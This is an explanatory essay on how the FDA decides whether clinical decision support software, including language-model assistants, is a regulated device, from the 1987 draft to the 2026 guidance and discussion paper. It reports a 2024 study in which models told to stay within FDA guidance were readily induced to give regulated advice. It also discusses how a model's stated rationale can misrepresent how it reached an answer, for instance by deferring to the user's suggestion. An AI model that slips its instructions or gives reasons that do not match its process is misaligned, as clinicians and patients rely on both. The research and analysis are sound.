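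The FDA decided that the statutory exclusion covers only software that informs, meaning software that offers options or gathers information without triggering an immediate or near-term action. Such software was not a device if a professional could review the basis for its advice, even when the condition was critical. If the professional could not, the FDA would regulate the software for serious and critical conditions and use enforcement discretion for the rest. For example, it would regulate an unexplained program for recognizing influenza, which it counted as serious, but would use enforcement discretion for one that chose a type of over-the-counter allergy medicine.

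The 1987 draft did not take the severity of the disease into account, and this scheme added it as a second safeguard where review was impossible. Akin Gump thought the resulting discretion "rather narrow", because the programs hardest to explain may be the ones that advise on serious illness.

The antibiotic program was still not a device, because its advice came from a guideline that the physician could read. The FDA's examples again included software that suggests a particular treatment based on such a guideline. Even software for some urgent calculations qualified for the exemption. One FDA example uses the Parkland formula to estimate how much intravenous fluid a burned patient needs. The usual version multiplies 4 milliliters by the patient's weight in kilograms and by the percentage of skin burned. For a 70-kilogram patient with burns over 30 percent of the body, the formula gives 8,400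 milliliters over 24 hours. Treatment can't wait long, but a physician can check the figure in less than a minute.

### The 2022 guidance: specific outputs and urgent decisions

The 2019 draft drew 108 comments, and the device makers' trade group AdvaMed called it an important step, according to MedTech Dive. The final version, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which the FDA issued on September 28, 2022, omitted the draft's risk categories and moved much of the argument from Criterion 4 to Criterion 3, the condition that software support or provide "recommendations" to a professional.

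Under the new reading, software that gave "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" was not making a recommendation. The FDA thought such software directed the professional to act and so replaced her judgment. For the same reason, the FDA ruled out software for time-critical decisions and any program that gave a patient's risk of a particular disease as a score or probability, or reported that a patient "may exhibit signs" of one.

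The agency's reason was automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The FDA distinguished errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because nothing prompted them. It argued that people are more likely to accept software output without considering other information when they are given a single answer rather than a list, and that urgency makes this worse. It cited a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision support, presented at an aerospace conference.

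The antibiotic program became a device, although neither the program nor the statute had changed. In a similar example from the FDA, software that names one specific chemotherapy drug based on the diagnosis and biopsy is a device, but software that lists the approved drugs for the same cancer is not a device if it also meets Criterion 4.

The maker of the antibiotic program could therefore have escaped regulation by listing two more antibiotics below the first. The revised SOFTWARE Act, with its rule about "a single treatment", had the same weakness. The 2022 guidance also accepted lists in order of priority, and a busy physician may take the first item. In one of the FDA's examples of acceptable software, the program decides which class of allergy drug is likely to work best for the patient and then lists the medicines in that class, so it makes a more important choice than the one it leaves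 to the physician.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, explaining how a product worked was no longer enough to keep some software from being classed as a device. In 2019, the FDA had written that an algorithm predicting heart problems after surgery in patients with type 1 diabetes would not be a device if the developer explained its logic, inputs and criteria. Under the 2022 guidance, the algorithm was a device because it predicted risk. The guidance also classed software that identifies possible opioid addiction as a device, citing only Criterion 3. The agency told readers to assume that its examples met any criterion it did not mention, so this software was a device even if a physician could fully review its reasoning.

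The FDA also narrowed the acceptable inputs. It interpreted "medical information about a patient" as the kind of information that professionals normally discuss with each other or with patients, and defined a "pattern", which the statute excludes, as repeated measurements. Software that analyzed hourly readings of blood oxygen and heart rate for signs of deterioration was therefore a device, but software that interpreted a hospital patient's daily blood panel and suggested several intravenous fluids could be exempt. The agency acknowledged a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling, but did not say how frequent results must be to form a pattern.

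### The revision of January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced the 2022 guidance without first publishing a draft or asking for comments. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that Commissioner Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in artificial intelligence, and notes that the guidance does not specifically mention artificial intelligence.

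Under the revision, software that gives a specific output still fails Criterion 3 and is therefore a device. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the statutory criteria, the FDA intends to use enforcement discretion. The antibiotic program qualifies when a patient's bacterium resists every suitable drug except one. The new policy does not cover the program if the guideline offers three equally good drugs and the program names only one.

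The same program may be used for patients with several appropriate antibiotics and for patients with only one, so its maker has to design for both. The safest design would list every appropriate antibiotic and name a single drug only when the others are unsuitable. This is better than the design encouraged by the 2022 guidance, which gave makers a reason to add drugs that no physician would choose. But according to an analysis in the National Law Review, the newer guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. Specialists often disagree about this, and published guidelines can conflict.

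Gonzalez and Newberger found it unclear why the agency chose enforcement discretion over a broader reading of Criterion 3. They note that developers get the same result for now, but the FDA can withdraw its discretion. The antibiotic program is thus back in roughly the position of an expert system under the 1987 draft. It is a device, and its maker depends on the FDA not to enforce the law.

The FDA treated risk scores similarly. It deleted the statement that they always fail Criterion 3, but listed several as products eligible for enforcement discretion. One predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test called BNP. The FDA would regulate the same software if it also used genomic data without established relevance, or if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The National Law Review describes another eligible program,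 which estimates longer-term risks after a lung transplant. A maker whose software predicts heart attacks over the next 30 days can't tell from these examples whether the FDA would regulate the software.

The rule on urgent decisions changed less than some accounts suggest. In 2022, the FDA had ruled out time-critical software under both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4. The January 6 text removed most of the Criterion 3 language, which Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* (2026) listed as a notable change. But at least one reference to time-critical software remained in the discussion of Criterion 3, and the National Law Review thought this might be an oversight. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), dated January 20, accordingly described the analysis of such software as spread across both criteria.

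On January 29, the FDA issued a corrected version that deleted references to time-critical decisions on pages 13 and 14. Software for time-critical decisions still fails Criterion 4 in this version, and the list of device examples still describes time-critical functions as failing "Criterion 3 or 4". Such software is therefore still a device. The new policy on single recommendations does not cover it either, because that policy requires software to meet Criterion 4.

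### The four criteria as the FDA now applies them

Software must meet all four criteria to be what the FDA calls Non-Device CDS.

Under Criterion 1 of the statute, software does not qualify for the exemption if it uses medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from systems that measure the body. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, the 2026 text clarifies that these systems measure continuously or almost continuously, and that vital signs taken at separate visits generally do not form a pattern.

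Criterion 2 requires the software to work with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis and test results or a published guideline. Since 2026, information that clinicians do not commonly discuss can also qualify if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that this change does not make clear how the FDA will treat tools that rely on novel data, proprietary algorithms or emerging evidence.

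Criterion 3 requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing her judgment. The FDA's 2022 definition of a professional covered anyone with a state license, registration or certification to provide health care, including physicians, social workers and technologists.

Criterion 4 is the independent review condition. Gonzalez and Newberger report that the 2026 guidance largely keeps the 2022 list of recommended disclosures, which the software or its labeling should provide:

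- the software's purpose, its intended professional users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, with instructions on how to obtain it, why it matters and what quality the data must have
- a plain-language summary of the logic or methods, such as a meta-analysis, an expert panel, statistical modeling or machine learning
- a description of the underlying data, so that the professional can judge whether it represents her own patients and whether the developer followed good practice, such as using separate data for development and validation
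- the results of clinical studies that tested the algorithm, including any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or highly variable
- relevant facts about the individual patient, and anything unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs

The FDA also wanted developers to identify the sources behind a recommendation and make them available to the user. It suggested that some developers might need to test whether users could understand the explanation. The FDA's advice is not binding, and a developer may use another approach that satisfies the statute.

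In the 2026 text, the FDA asks for less detail. Developers can summarize the "general approach" behind a recommendation at a level that suits the user. They should avoid "information overload" by putting the information most relevant to the decision first. Gonzalez and Newberger welcomed the change on behalf of companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, which had found the 2022 list virtually impossible to satisfy.

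Two examples from 2022 show that a product could disclose a good deal and still fail the independent review condition. One product suggested follow-up after a mammogram report, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. Its labeling gave summary performance figures but did not adequately identify the inputs, describe how the cases were distributed among clinics and types of patient, or name the variables that most influenced a recommendation. The other product ranked treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies. It failed because it did not provide the full study reports or identify which studies best matched the patient.

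Most of the listed disclosures describe the product in general, and a physician might read them once, if at all. Only the last concerns the patient she is treating. If the antibiotic program reports that it found no recent kidney test, she can order one before she prescribes. A statement that the program performed well in a study of 5,000 patients doesn't help her identify what to check for this patient. Participants in the FDA's 1996 workshop had already argued over whether users needed explanations or accuracy figures, and the FDA asks for both in its guidance.

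The list also brings back something close to the word "competent", which Congress had left out. In its examples of software that satisfies Criterion 4, the FDA specifies that the use is not time-critical and that the intended user should have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines or studies behind the advice.

### The antibiotic program with one fact changed

The table compares the original program with three variations. In each variation, everything else about the program stays the same.

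| Program | 2017 draft | 2019 draft | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names one antibiotic from a published guideline, with time to review | Not a device | Not a device | Device | Device, but no enforcement if only one antibiotic is appropriate |
| Same program, for urgent use | Probably not a device | Unclear | Device | Device |
| Same program, but analyzes spectroscopy data | Device | Device | Device | Device |
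| Same program, but based on undisclosed data | Device | Device, with no enforcement for non-serious conditions | Device | Device |

In the urgent version, the patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the physician must choose a drug within minutes. The 2017 draft had no rule on urgency. Under the 2019 draft, software for critical conditions could qualify for the exemption if the professional could review its basis, but software whose information triggers an immediate action could not, so whether the program was a device depends on which passage one applies. Since 2022 the program has clearly been a device. It remains one in 2026 even if only one antibiotic could work, when a physician might have the least to review.

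A maker can avoid this result by labeling the program for non-urgent use. Physicians in the emergency department may still use it, since the hospital has already installed it. Their use alone would not necessarily make the program a device, because device status depends on intended use.

Spectroscopy identifies substances by how they absorb or emit light. If the program analyzes spectroscopy data from the patient's sample to work out which infection she has, it fails Criterion 1. The first three texts all list a similar program as a device, one that analyzes spinal fluid in this way to tell tuberculous from viral meningitis in children. The 2026 guidance contrasts spectroscopy with an antibiotic recommendation. If a laboratory instead runs the analysis on its own equipment and reports the name of the bacterium, the program can use that name as ordinary medical information. The physician sees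 the same recommendation and can review the same guideline in both cases, but in the second case the laboratory is responsible for interpreting the signal, usually with a regulated device.

In the last variation, instead of using a guideline, the maker trained the program on hospital records and does not describe them. The physician can see the name of the drug but not why the program prefers it. The program fails Criterion 4 under every version of the guidance. Only the 2019 draft would have spared it, and only if the infection was minor. The 2026 policy on single recommendations does not help, because a program must meet Criterion 4 to qualify. If the maker described the records and the method to users but kept the records private, the program would still have failed Criterion 4 in 2017 but could have met it under each of the later texts.

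### Whether the FDA went beyond the statute

Complaints that the FDA was reading the exclusion too narrowly began before 2022. In comments on the 2019 draft, the Federation of American Hospitals (FAH, 2020) reminded the agency that Congress had wanted to avoid over-regulating rapidly evolving technologies, and argued that the draft strayed from the statutory language. The 2022 final guidance provoked much stronger objections, and McCarty (2026) wrote in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that it had "set a dismal record for pushback".

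In February 2023, the CDS Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA to rescind the guidance. The coalition objected that the guidance differed materially from the draft the public had commented on, according to Health Law Advisor, a blog of the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The agency replied in March that it needed more time. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, accused the FDA of deviating from the Cures Act in an April 2024 press release, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. The FDA denied the petition and defended its position in January 2025, but loosened some of the same rules a year later.

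The coalition's procedural objection was fair because people who commented on risk categories in 2019 had no chance to comment on a rule against single outputs. The 2026 revision had no comment period at all, yet Medmarc observed that it did not provoke a similar backlash. Health Law Advisor warned that opponents of the looser rules could exploit the lack of a comment period.

On the substance, the critics have the better argument about single outputs. The Act refers to "recommendations" and does not require a list. If a colleague tells a physician to use a certain antibiotic, most people would call that a recommendation. Congress also addressed over-reliance in a separate clause, which is the basis for Criterion 4. That clause would have much less effect if every specific answer failed Criterion 3 because users might over-rely on it. The FDA answered that a directive replaces judgment instead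 of informing it. This is plausible for an alarm that directs a nurse to act, but less so for a drug name displayed beside the guideline and the patient's test results.

The FDA's case is stronger on urgent decisions, because nobody can review the basis for a recommendation without time to read it. Covington reports that some people criticized the 2022 limit because time is not among the statutory criteria, but in 2026 the FDA tied the limit to the Act's wording by relying on Criterion 4. The CDS Coalition had itself recognized the importance of time in earlier voluntary guidelines. According to MobiHealthNews' *CDS Coalition drops voluntary guidelines for unregulated clinical decision support software*, the coalition asked whether software was transparent, whether its user was trained well enough to decide without it, and whether it gave the user enough time to reflect. The coalition used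 these questions to decide which unregulated software needed extra validation, so it did not concede that a lack of time makes software a device.

A rule against all urgent uses may still be too broad. A physician can verify the fluid calculation for a burned patient in seconds, but may need an hour to review a ranking of cancer drugs based on forty studies. A better test would compare the time available with the time the review takes, although the FDA would find this harder to apply than a general rule.

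There is also a dispute about what the FDA should examine. Under the statute, the exemption depends on what the maker intends, but the guidance focuses mostly on what the software and its labeling disclose. Akin Gump described the user's ability to review the basis for the software's advice as a "proxy" for the maker's intent. The proxy is reasonable because a company that conceals its program's reasoning can hardly intend physicians to review it. Evans and Ossorio had also found that makers' own statements tend to decide questions of intent, so the FDA can realistically enforce a test based on labeling. The test's weakness is that a company can publish every item on the list while expecting physicians to accept the program's advice without reading any of them.

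If a software maker sued the FDA, the court would not have to accept the agency's reading, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that courts must interpret ambiguous statutes for themselves. Software companies now have less reason to sue, since enforcement discretion gives many of them what they wanted, so a court may not soon decide whether a single recommendation meets Criterion 3.

Lawyers have disagreed about how much the 2026 revision changed. Cooley thought much of it reframed earlier interpretations, apart from a few significant updates. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the FDA now read the exemption more broadly, and asked whether the agency had "prioritized innovation over patient safety". They thought the FDA had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but warned that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if nobody had properly validated them.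 These views are compatible because the FDA considerably changed which devices it intends to regulate while barely changing which programs it considers devices.

### Australia and the European Union

Australia adopted a similar exemption in February 2021. Decision support software qualifies if it does not directly process or analyze a medical image or a signal from another device, if its only purpose is to provide or support recommendations to health professionals, and if its maker does not intend it to replace their clinical judgment. The regulation does not expressly require the software to let health professionals review the basis for its advice. Exempt software is still a medical device. Its supplier does not have to enter it in the national register, but must meet the basic requirements for safety and performance and report serious incidents. The Australian exemption is closer to the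 FDA's drafts of the 1980s than to the Cures Act. The antibiotic program would probably be exempt in Australia, even if it named one drug when several were suitable.

The European Union has no comparable exemption for software that a professional can check. Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, classifies software by the harm that decisions based on its information could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. It moves to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The antibiotic program would need an outside assessment in Europe even if it showed the guideline on the screen, and the version for sepsis could fall into class III.

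## Language models that advise clinicians

A large language model, which writes text in response to whatever a person types, can recommend an antibiotic. If a physician enters a patient's laboratory result, allergies and kidney function and asks what to prescribe, the model names a drug and gives reasons for it. She might notice little difference from a program built only to apply an antibiotic guideline. But the maker of that program chose the question it would answer, while the maker of a general model may never have thought about urinary infections and may have other customers who use the same model for unrelated work, such as drafting a lease.

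### A rule for programs with a fixed purpose

Device law starts with a product's intended use, but a general language model has no single use. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, attribute this breadth to training on diverse, nonspecific and often very large datasets, and note that products built on these models converse with both professionals and laypeople. In November 2024, the FDA held its first advisory committee meeting on generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. Aldo Badano, who directs an FDA division that studies imaging and software, told the committee that open-ended inputs and outputs made it hard to define a product's intended use, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. He also noted that the underlying model often comes from a company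 other than the device maker.

Makers of general models usually disclaim medical use. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review from October 2026, reports that the models' terms warn against using them for clinical decisions, but that the public increasingly does so. The disclaimer carries legal weight because intended use depends largely on what makers say. It is also more believable than the one for the urine test app that Thompson described to Congress, because that app's maker promoted it for managing diabetes. A company that sells a model for every kind of writing can honestly say that it did not build a medical product. If it then advertises the model to hospitals for diagnosis, the disclaimer carries much less weight. The disclaimer is weakened less if the company only publishes the model's scores on medical licensing questions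 and says nothing about clinics.

The FDA regulates software function by function, which helps with products that combine a few fixed functions. For example, a tool that transcribes clinical notes would probably fall outside FDA oversight, but if the same software suggested diagnoses or treatments, the agency could regulate those suggestions (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). With a language model, the user can move from one function to the other in a sentence, as when a physician finishes dictating her note and asks whether she has missed anything.

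The Cures Act exclusion covers only software that advises health care professionals, so general chatbots that answer patients cannot rely on it. These chatbots currently stay outside FDA review because their makers do not offer them as medical products. MedTech Dive reports that some ethicists and patient advocates want this to change. Kellie Owens, who teaches medical ethics at New York University, called commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous health applications of generative AI. A company that sells a model to clinicians for use in treatment can hardly deny a medical purpose, so its product is a device unless it meets all four statutory criteria.

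### A clinician's model under the four criteria

Suppose a company builds an assistant on somebody else's general model, sells it only to licensed clinicians and promotes it for questions about treatment.

Criterion 1 rules out images and signals, and the company can meet it by accepting only text. A physician may describe a rash in words, but then she has interpreted it herself. If she can upload a photograph and the company intends the model to analyze it, the product is a device. The same applies to a page of readings copied from a continuous monitor, which the FDA would probably consider a pattern even if typed as numbers. Some companies have accepted regulation for this kind of work. The FDA has granted breakthrough designation, which gives makers closer contact with reviewers, to generative tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft the reports, and to one that analyzes pathology images.

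Under Criterion 2, a typed history and a published guideline are ordinary medical information. But the company cannot list beforehand all the inputs its software will receive. One user might enter a potassium level and another the results of an experimental gene panel whose relevance nobody has established.

Criterion 3 is harder to meet. The model lists four antibiotics when a clinician asks for the options, but it names one when she asks which to give, and a specific answer fails this criterion. The output's regulatory status therefore depends on how she phrases the question. To meet the criterion, the company might instruct the model always to offer several options, never to estimate the risk of a disease, and to decline urgent cases.

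Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested whether instructions could keep two popular language models, neither authorized as a device, within the FDA's guidelines. They told the models to follow the guidelines, then tried to induce them to give the kind of decision support that the agency regulates. Both models readily provided it across a range of clinical scenarios.

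The experiment measured the form of the advice, so device-like output could still be excellent medical advice. Weissman and colleagues called such output a violation of FDA requirements, which goes a little far, because the guidance is not binding and answering a question does not by itself make a model a device. Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions more closely. Still, a company cannot assume that a hidden instruction will keep its product within the exclusion. Once its own tests show that the instruction fails, the company will find it harder to argue that it intended the product to give only lists of options.

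A company can supply some of the disclosures that Criterion 4 calls for, such as the product's purpose, its users, and its accuracy on test cases. The plain-language summary of the logic is harder to make useful. The company could accurately describe the model as "a neural network trained to predict text and then adjusted to give answers that people rated highly," but this gives a physician nothing to check. The company also may not know what data the model's developer used, in which case it cannot tell the physician whether those data represent patients like hers.

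A language model has one advantage here over most fixed programs. It can flag a missing kidney test result, and the physician can ask why it did not recommend another drug or what would change its recommendation. A good answer may help her more than a page of labeling.

The last obstacle is that the FDA does not accept urgent uses under Criterion 4, and a conversation can become urgent halfway through. A physician might ask about a patient's cough and, ten minutes later, type that the patient can't breathe. If the model refuses to continue, it stays closer to qualifying for the exclusion but may leave the physician without help she wants.

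A narrow product could probably satisfy all four criteria if it handled only text, offered several options each time, showed passages from named guidelines, and excluded emergencies. An assistant that answers any question a clinician types will sometimes give regulated kinds of advice, however its maker labels it.

### Whether a written reason is the basis for an answer

MYCIN explained its conclusions by displaying the rules it had applied. A language model generates its explanation by the same process as its recommendation, and the explanation may not describe how the recommendation came about. For example, if a physician writes that she suspects pneumonia and asks for an opinion, the model may agree partly because she suggested it, but give only the fever and the cough as reasons. She could then mistake those reasons for independent support for her own idea, and nothing on the screen would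 show that her suggestion had influenced the answer.

The statute requires that a clinician be able to review "the basis" for a recommendation, which could mean the process that produced it or the evidence that justifies it. These are the same for a program that runs a guideline, but they can differ for a language model. In its guidance, the FDA asks for both the sources and a summary of the logic.

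Language models have a fair chance of qualifying under the second meaning. If the model recommends a drug and cites a guideline, the physician can find the passage in the guideline and compare it with the patient's chart. She then no longer needs to know how the model chose the drug. This resembles the FDA's 2017 test, which required users to be able to reach the same recommendation on their own. Advice from a colleague works similarly, since people also give reasons that do not fully describe how they decided.

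A citation has to be real and has to support the claim. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce incorrect output that looks authentic, and a clinician can't tell a made-up reference from a real one until she opens it. Checking 12 references at two minutes each would take her 24 minutes, which is longer than many clinic visits, so she will probably open only one or two.

Citations help least when a recommendation depends on weighing several considerations against each other. For example, a frail patient may have an infection, poor kidney function and a history of falls, with a separate guideline for each. The model may quote all three guidelines correctly and still give the falls too little weight. No passage settles how much weight each problem should get, so the physician has to rely on the model's written rationale, which may not reflect what produced the recommendation.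 If it doesn't, she can still judge whether the argument is sound, but she can't use it to find an error that arose elsewhere.

The FDA has suggested that some developers test whether users understand an explanation. A company could pass such a test with an explanation that every physician understands but that has little to do with how the model works. A physician can therefore reasonably base her independent review on sources that she can open and that justify the recommendation by themselves. A fluent paragraph of reasons without such sources appears to offer much more than the bare list of diagnoses that troubled FDA officials in 1988, but it is closer to that list than to a recommendation she can review.

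### How makers describe their products

Suzanne Levy Friedman, a device lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said companies are focusing on administrative work or on following up established guidelines until the agency clarifies its position, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". The glucose sensor company Dexcom, for example, added a generative feature in 2024 that analyzes users' data and gives personalized wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature did not need a premarket submission, a claim based on its wellness purpose rather than on review by a clinician.

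UpDoc instead sought clearance. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced on June 25, 2026, that it had clearance for what it describes as the first medical software to use patient-facing language models. Yet after the FDA published its discussion paper that August, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative.

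UpDoc's design may explain the discrepancy. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes software that gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin instructions based on a health care provider's treatment plan. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, explains that one component holds the conversation while another computes the insulin instruction from the provider's algorithm, glucose targets and safety rules. If so, the language model talks to the patient but does not choose the dose. The department may not have counted such a product as generative, though this is a guess because the spokesperson did not mention UpDoc.

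In this design, the clinician approves the dosing rule before the software runs, and the software then applies it without her reviewing each use. She has time to examine the rule, whereas the operator of the Therac-25 had no such chance to examine the beam. But she cannot catch a number that the patient misstates or the conversation component records incorrectly, and the patient may not notice the error either.

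### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency stressed that the paper was neither draft nor final guidance and did not address whether its ideas fit the FDA's existing legal powers. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the proposals in detail. Its author had lobbied for some of them since 2024, so the account is more reliable on what the FDA proposed than on whether the proposals are good ideas.

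The FDA would place each function on a grid with two axes. The first is what the software does. At the lowest level it gives information that doesn't direct the user, such as a cardiovascular risk score. At higher levels it pushes the user toward an action, then acts under a clinician's supervision, then acts without supervision. The second axis is how much harm would follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low on this axis and advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency room ranks high, though both are only information. Among software that acts without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting the orders for clot-dissolving drugs in a stroke.

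Supervision by a clinician thus lowers a product's risk without exempting it, much as reviewers in 1991 gave the maker of a urology machine credit for later human checks. The FDA also suggested moving products for patients toward the severe end, because patients cannot check the output. It would consider how a conversation is likely to develop, since a chat that starts with general information may end by telling the user what to do. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make such an answer less directive. Crowell & Moring advised companies in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* that substance and context, not labels, would determine whether an answer is directive.

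That approach is stricter about labels than the law that determines which products are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) noted that the FDA left open the question of which products are devices. The agency acknowledged that "some or all" of the generative functions now in use in health care might lie outside the focus of its oversight, but did not say which. A company that sells an assistant to clinicians can learn from the FDA's discussion paper how the agency might rank the assistant's risk, but not whether the assistant is a device or which of the three device classes corresponds to a given place on the grid.

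The FDA proposed to review products before sale by judging their competency. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes a description of this approach as "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". Examiners test a medical student on a sample of knowledge and skills, not on every patient she might meet, and supervisors watch her work before she practices. A product that accepts any question cannot be tested exhaustively either, as Gemignani said of much simpler programs in 1988.

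The first stage would be benchmarking, or running the finished product through large numbers of test cases. The FDA wants to test the device as clinicians or patients will use it, not the general model underneath. It listed ten elements: three on safety, four on clinical proficiency, two on how well performance holds up across users and repeated runs, and one on software that carries out tasks by itself. Under safety, for example, testers would try to draw the product outside its intended scope over several turns and mark it down for refusing too much. They would also count false confidence on a contested question as a safety failure. Sending every patient to the emergency room would count as an error, as would missing a heart attack.

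Automation bias appears in the list under communication, so testers might examine whether an answer's wording encourages users to accept it. None of the ten elements, as Innolitics summarizes them, tests whether a stated rationale matches how the model reached its answer.

In the second stage, makers would confirm performance in clinical conditions. The FDA described five methods, with increasing exposure of patients:

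- running the product on records of past patients
- running it in "shadow" beside ordinary care, with its output hidden from the staff
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial

Not every product would need the last of these. When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggested comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". Half of clinicians are at or above the median, so a product that only matches it could mislead many of its users. The comparison also measures the software alone. Nobody reads the output in a shadow test, so patients are safe, but the test cannot show whether a physician would have caught the mistakes.

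After a product goes on sale, its maker might repeat the benchmarks, watch for changes in performance and have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs. The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return. Innolitics favors this trade because a premarket study tests one version of a model, months before launch, while monitoring continues as the model changes. That is correct, but sampling finds rare errors slowly. If a product answers 10,000 questions a week and one answer in a thousand is dangerous, it gives ten dangerous answers a week. Clinicians who review 1 percent of all answers will see a dangerous one about every ten weeks, by which time the product will have given about a hundred. Detection will take longer if they don't recognize the first one they see.

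The FDA also suggested a voluntary file in which the developer of a general model could describe its architecture, training data and known failures in health care. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. This would help the agency oversee companies that build on other developers' models, but only if those developers take part. The FDA noted their "limited incentive to disclose". The file would not help clinicians with independent review, because its contents would stay confidential.

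### Objections and the next steps

Law firms and trade groups had disagreed about the FDA's powers before the paper appeared. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that, after the 2024 committee meeting, the device makers' group AdvaMed argued that the agency could already regulate generative products adequately, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways. Lenz (2026) wrote in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the premarket ideas seemed to fit existing processes but that some of the monitoring might require new authority.

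The word "competency" drew a different objection. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. States license physicians and the FDA reviews products, and an examination modeled on credentialing seems to combine the two. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because measuring how often a product gives a right answer is ordinary device review, whatever the agency calls it. The difficulty is the legal standard for premarket notification, which requires a comparison with a device already on sale rather than with a median clinician.

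The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) also objected to the word, because it implies "human-like or generalized competence", and asked for tests of specific tasks instead. The Chamber wanted the FDA to decide whether a function is a device, including under the Cures Act exclusions, before rating its risk. It warned that sharp lines on the grid would lead companies to design around them. The 2022 guidance had that effect when it made listing several antibiotics preferable to naming one.

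The Chamber also argued that the FDA should not presume that products for patients are riskier. It considered the path from output to action more important, including "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" and the urgency of the case. This is close to the 1987 test, but it adds time as a factor and would require someone to examine the reviewer's qualifications.

Provider organizations told the FDA that developers, rather than doctors, should be responsible for generative AI devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The telehealth lobby ATA Action also called for manufacturer accountability (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). An exemption based on human review shifts responsibility toward clinicians, because it relies on them as the safeguard.

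In October 2026, the FDA put a draft guidance on generative AI among its top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The main guidance documents also took years after a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, and the agency made policy through individual decisions in the meantime.

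### Software that reaches patients without a prior check

The FDA already lets some generative AI products reach patients without premarket authorization. Companies in a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) don't need that authorization while they collect data from ordinary use, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured talk therapy, through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

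A clinician has no time during a live call to approve each reply before the patient hears it. A therapist might read a transcript the next day, but the patient will already have heard the replies. The reasoning behind the 1987 exemption therefore cannot justify exempting such a product from review. The justification has to come from the data and from any limits the pilot sets on who may call.

At a November 2025 meeting on digital mental health devices, a year before MedTech Dive's report, the FDA's advisers recommended a different order, with rigorous randomized trials before sale and monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq. They wanted the trials to follow patients long enough to detect lasting effects and harms, and they wanted clear procedures for passing a patient to a human. They were also concerned about "scope creep", where people use a product outside the conditions in which its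 maker validated it. A patient who calls about poor sleep and then mentions suicide has changed the scope of the conversation, and the software has to recognize this before any clinician knows what he said.

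## Experiments on whether clinicians catch wrong advice

The exemption is based on the assumption that a clinician who sees software's advice before it affects the patient will catch serious mistakes in it. Researchers have tested this assumption since the 1990s, mostly by giving clinicians cases or images with advice that was sometimes wrong and counting how often they followed it. Few of these experiments used software that would be exempt today, so some of the results are more relevant to the exemption than others.

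### What a reviewer needs

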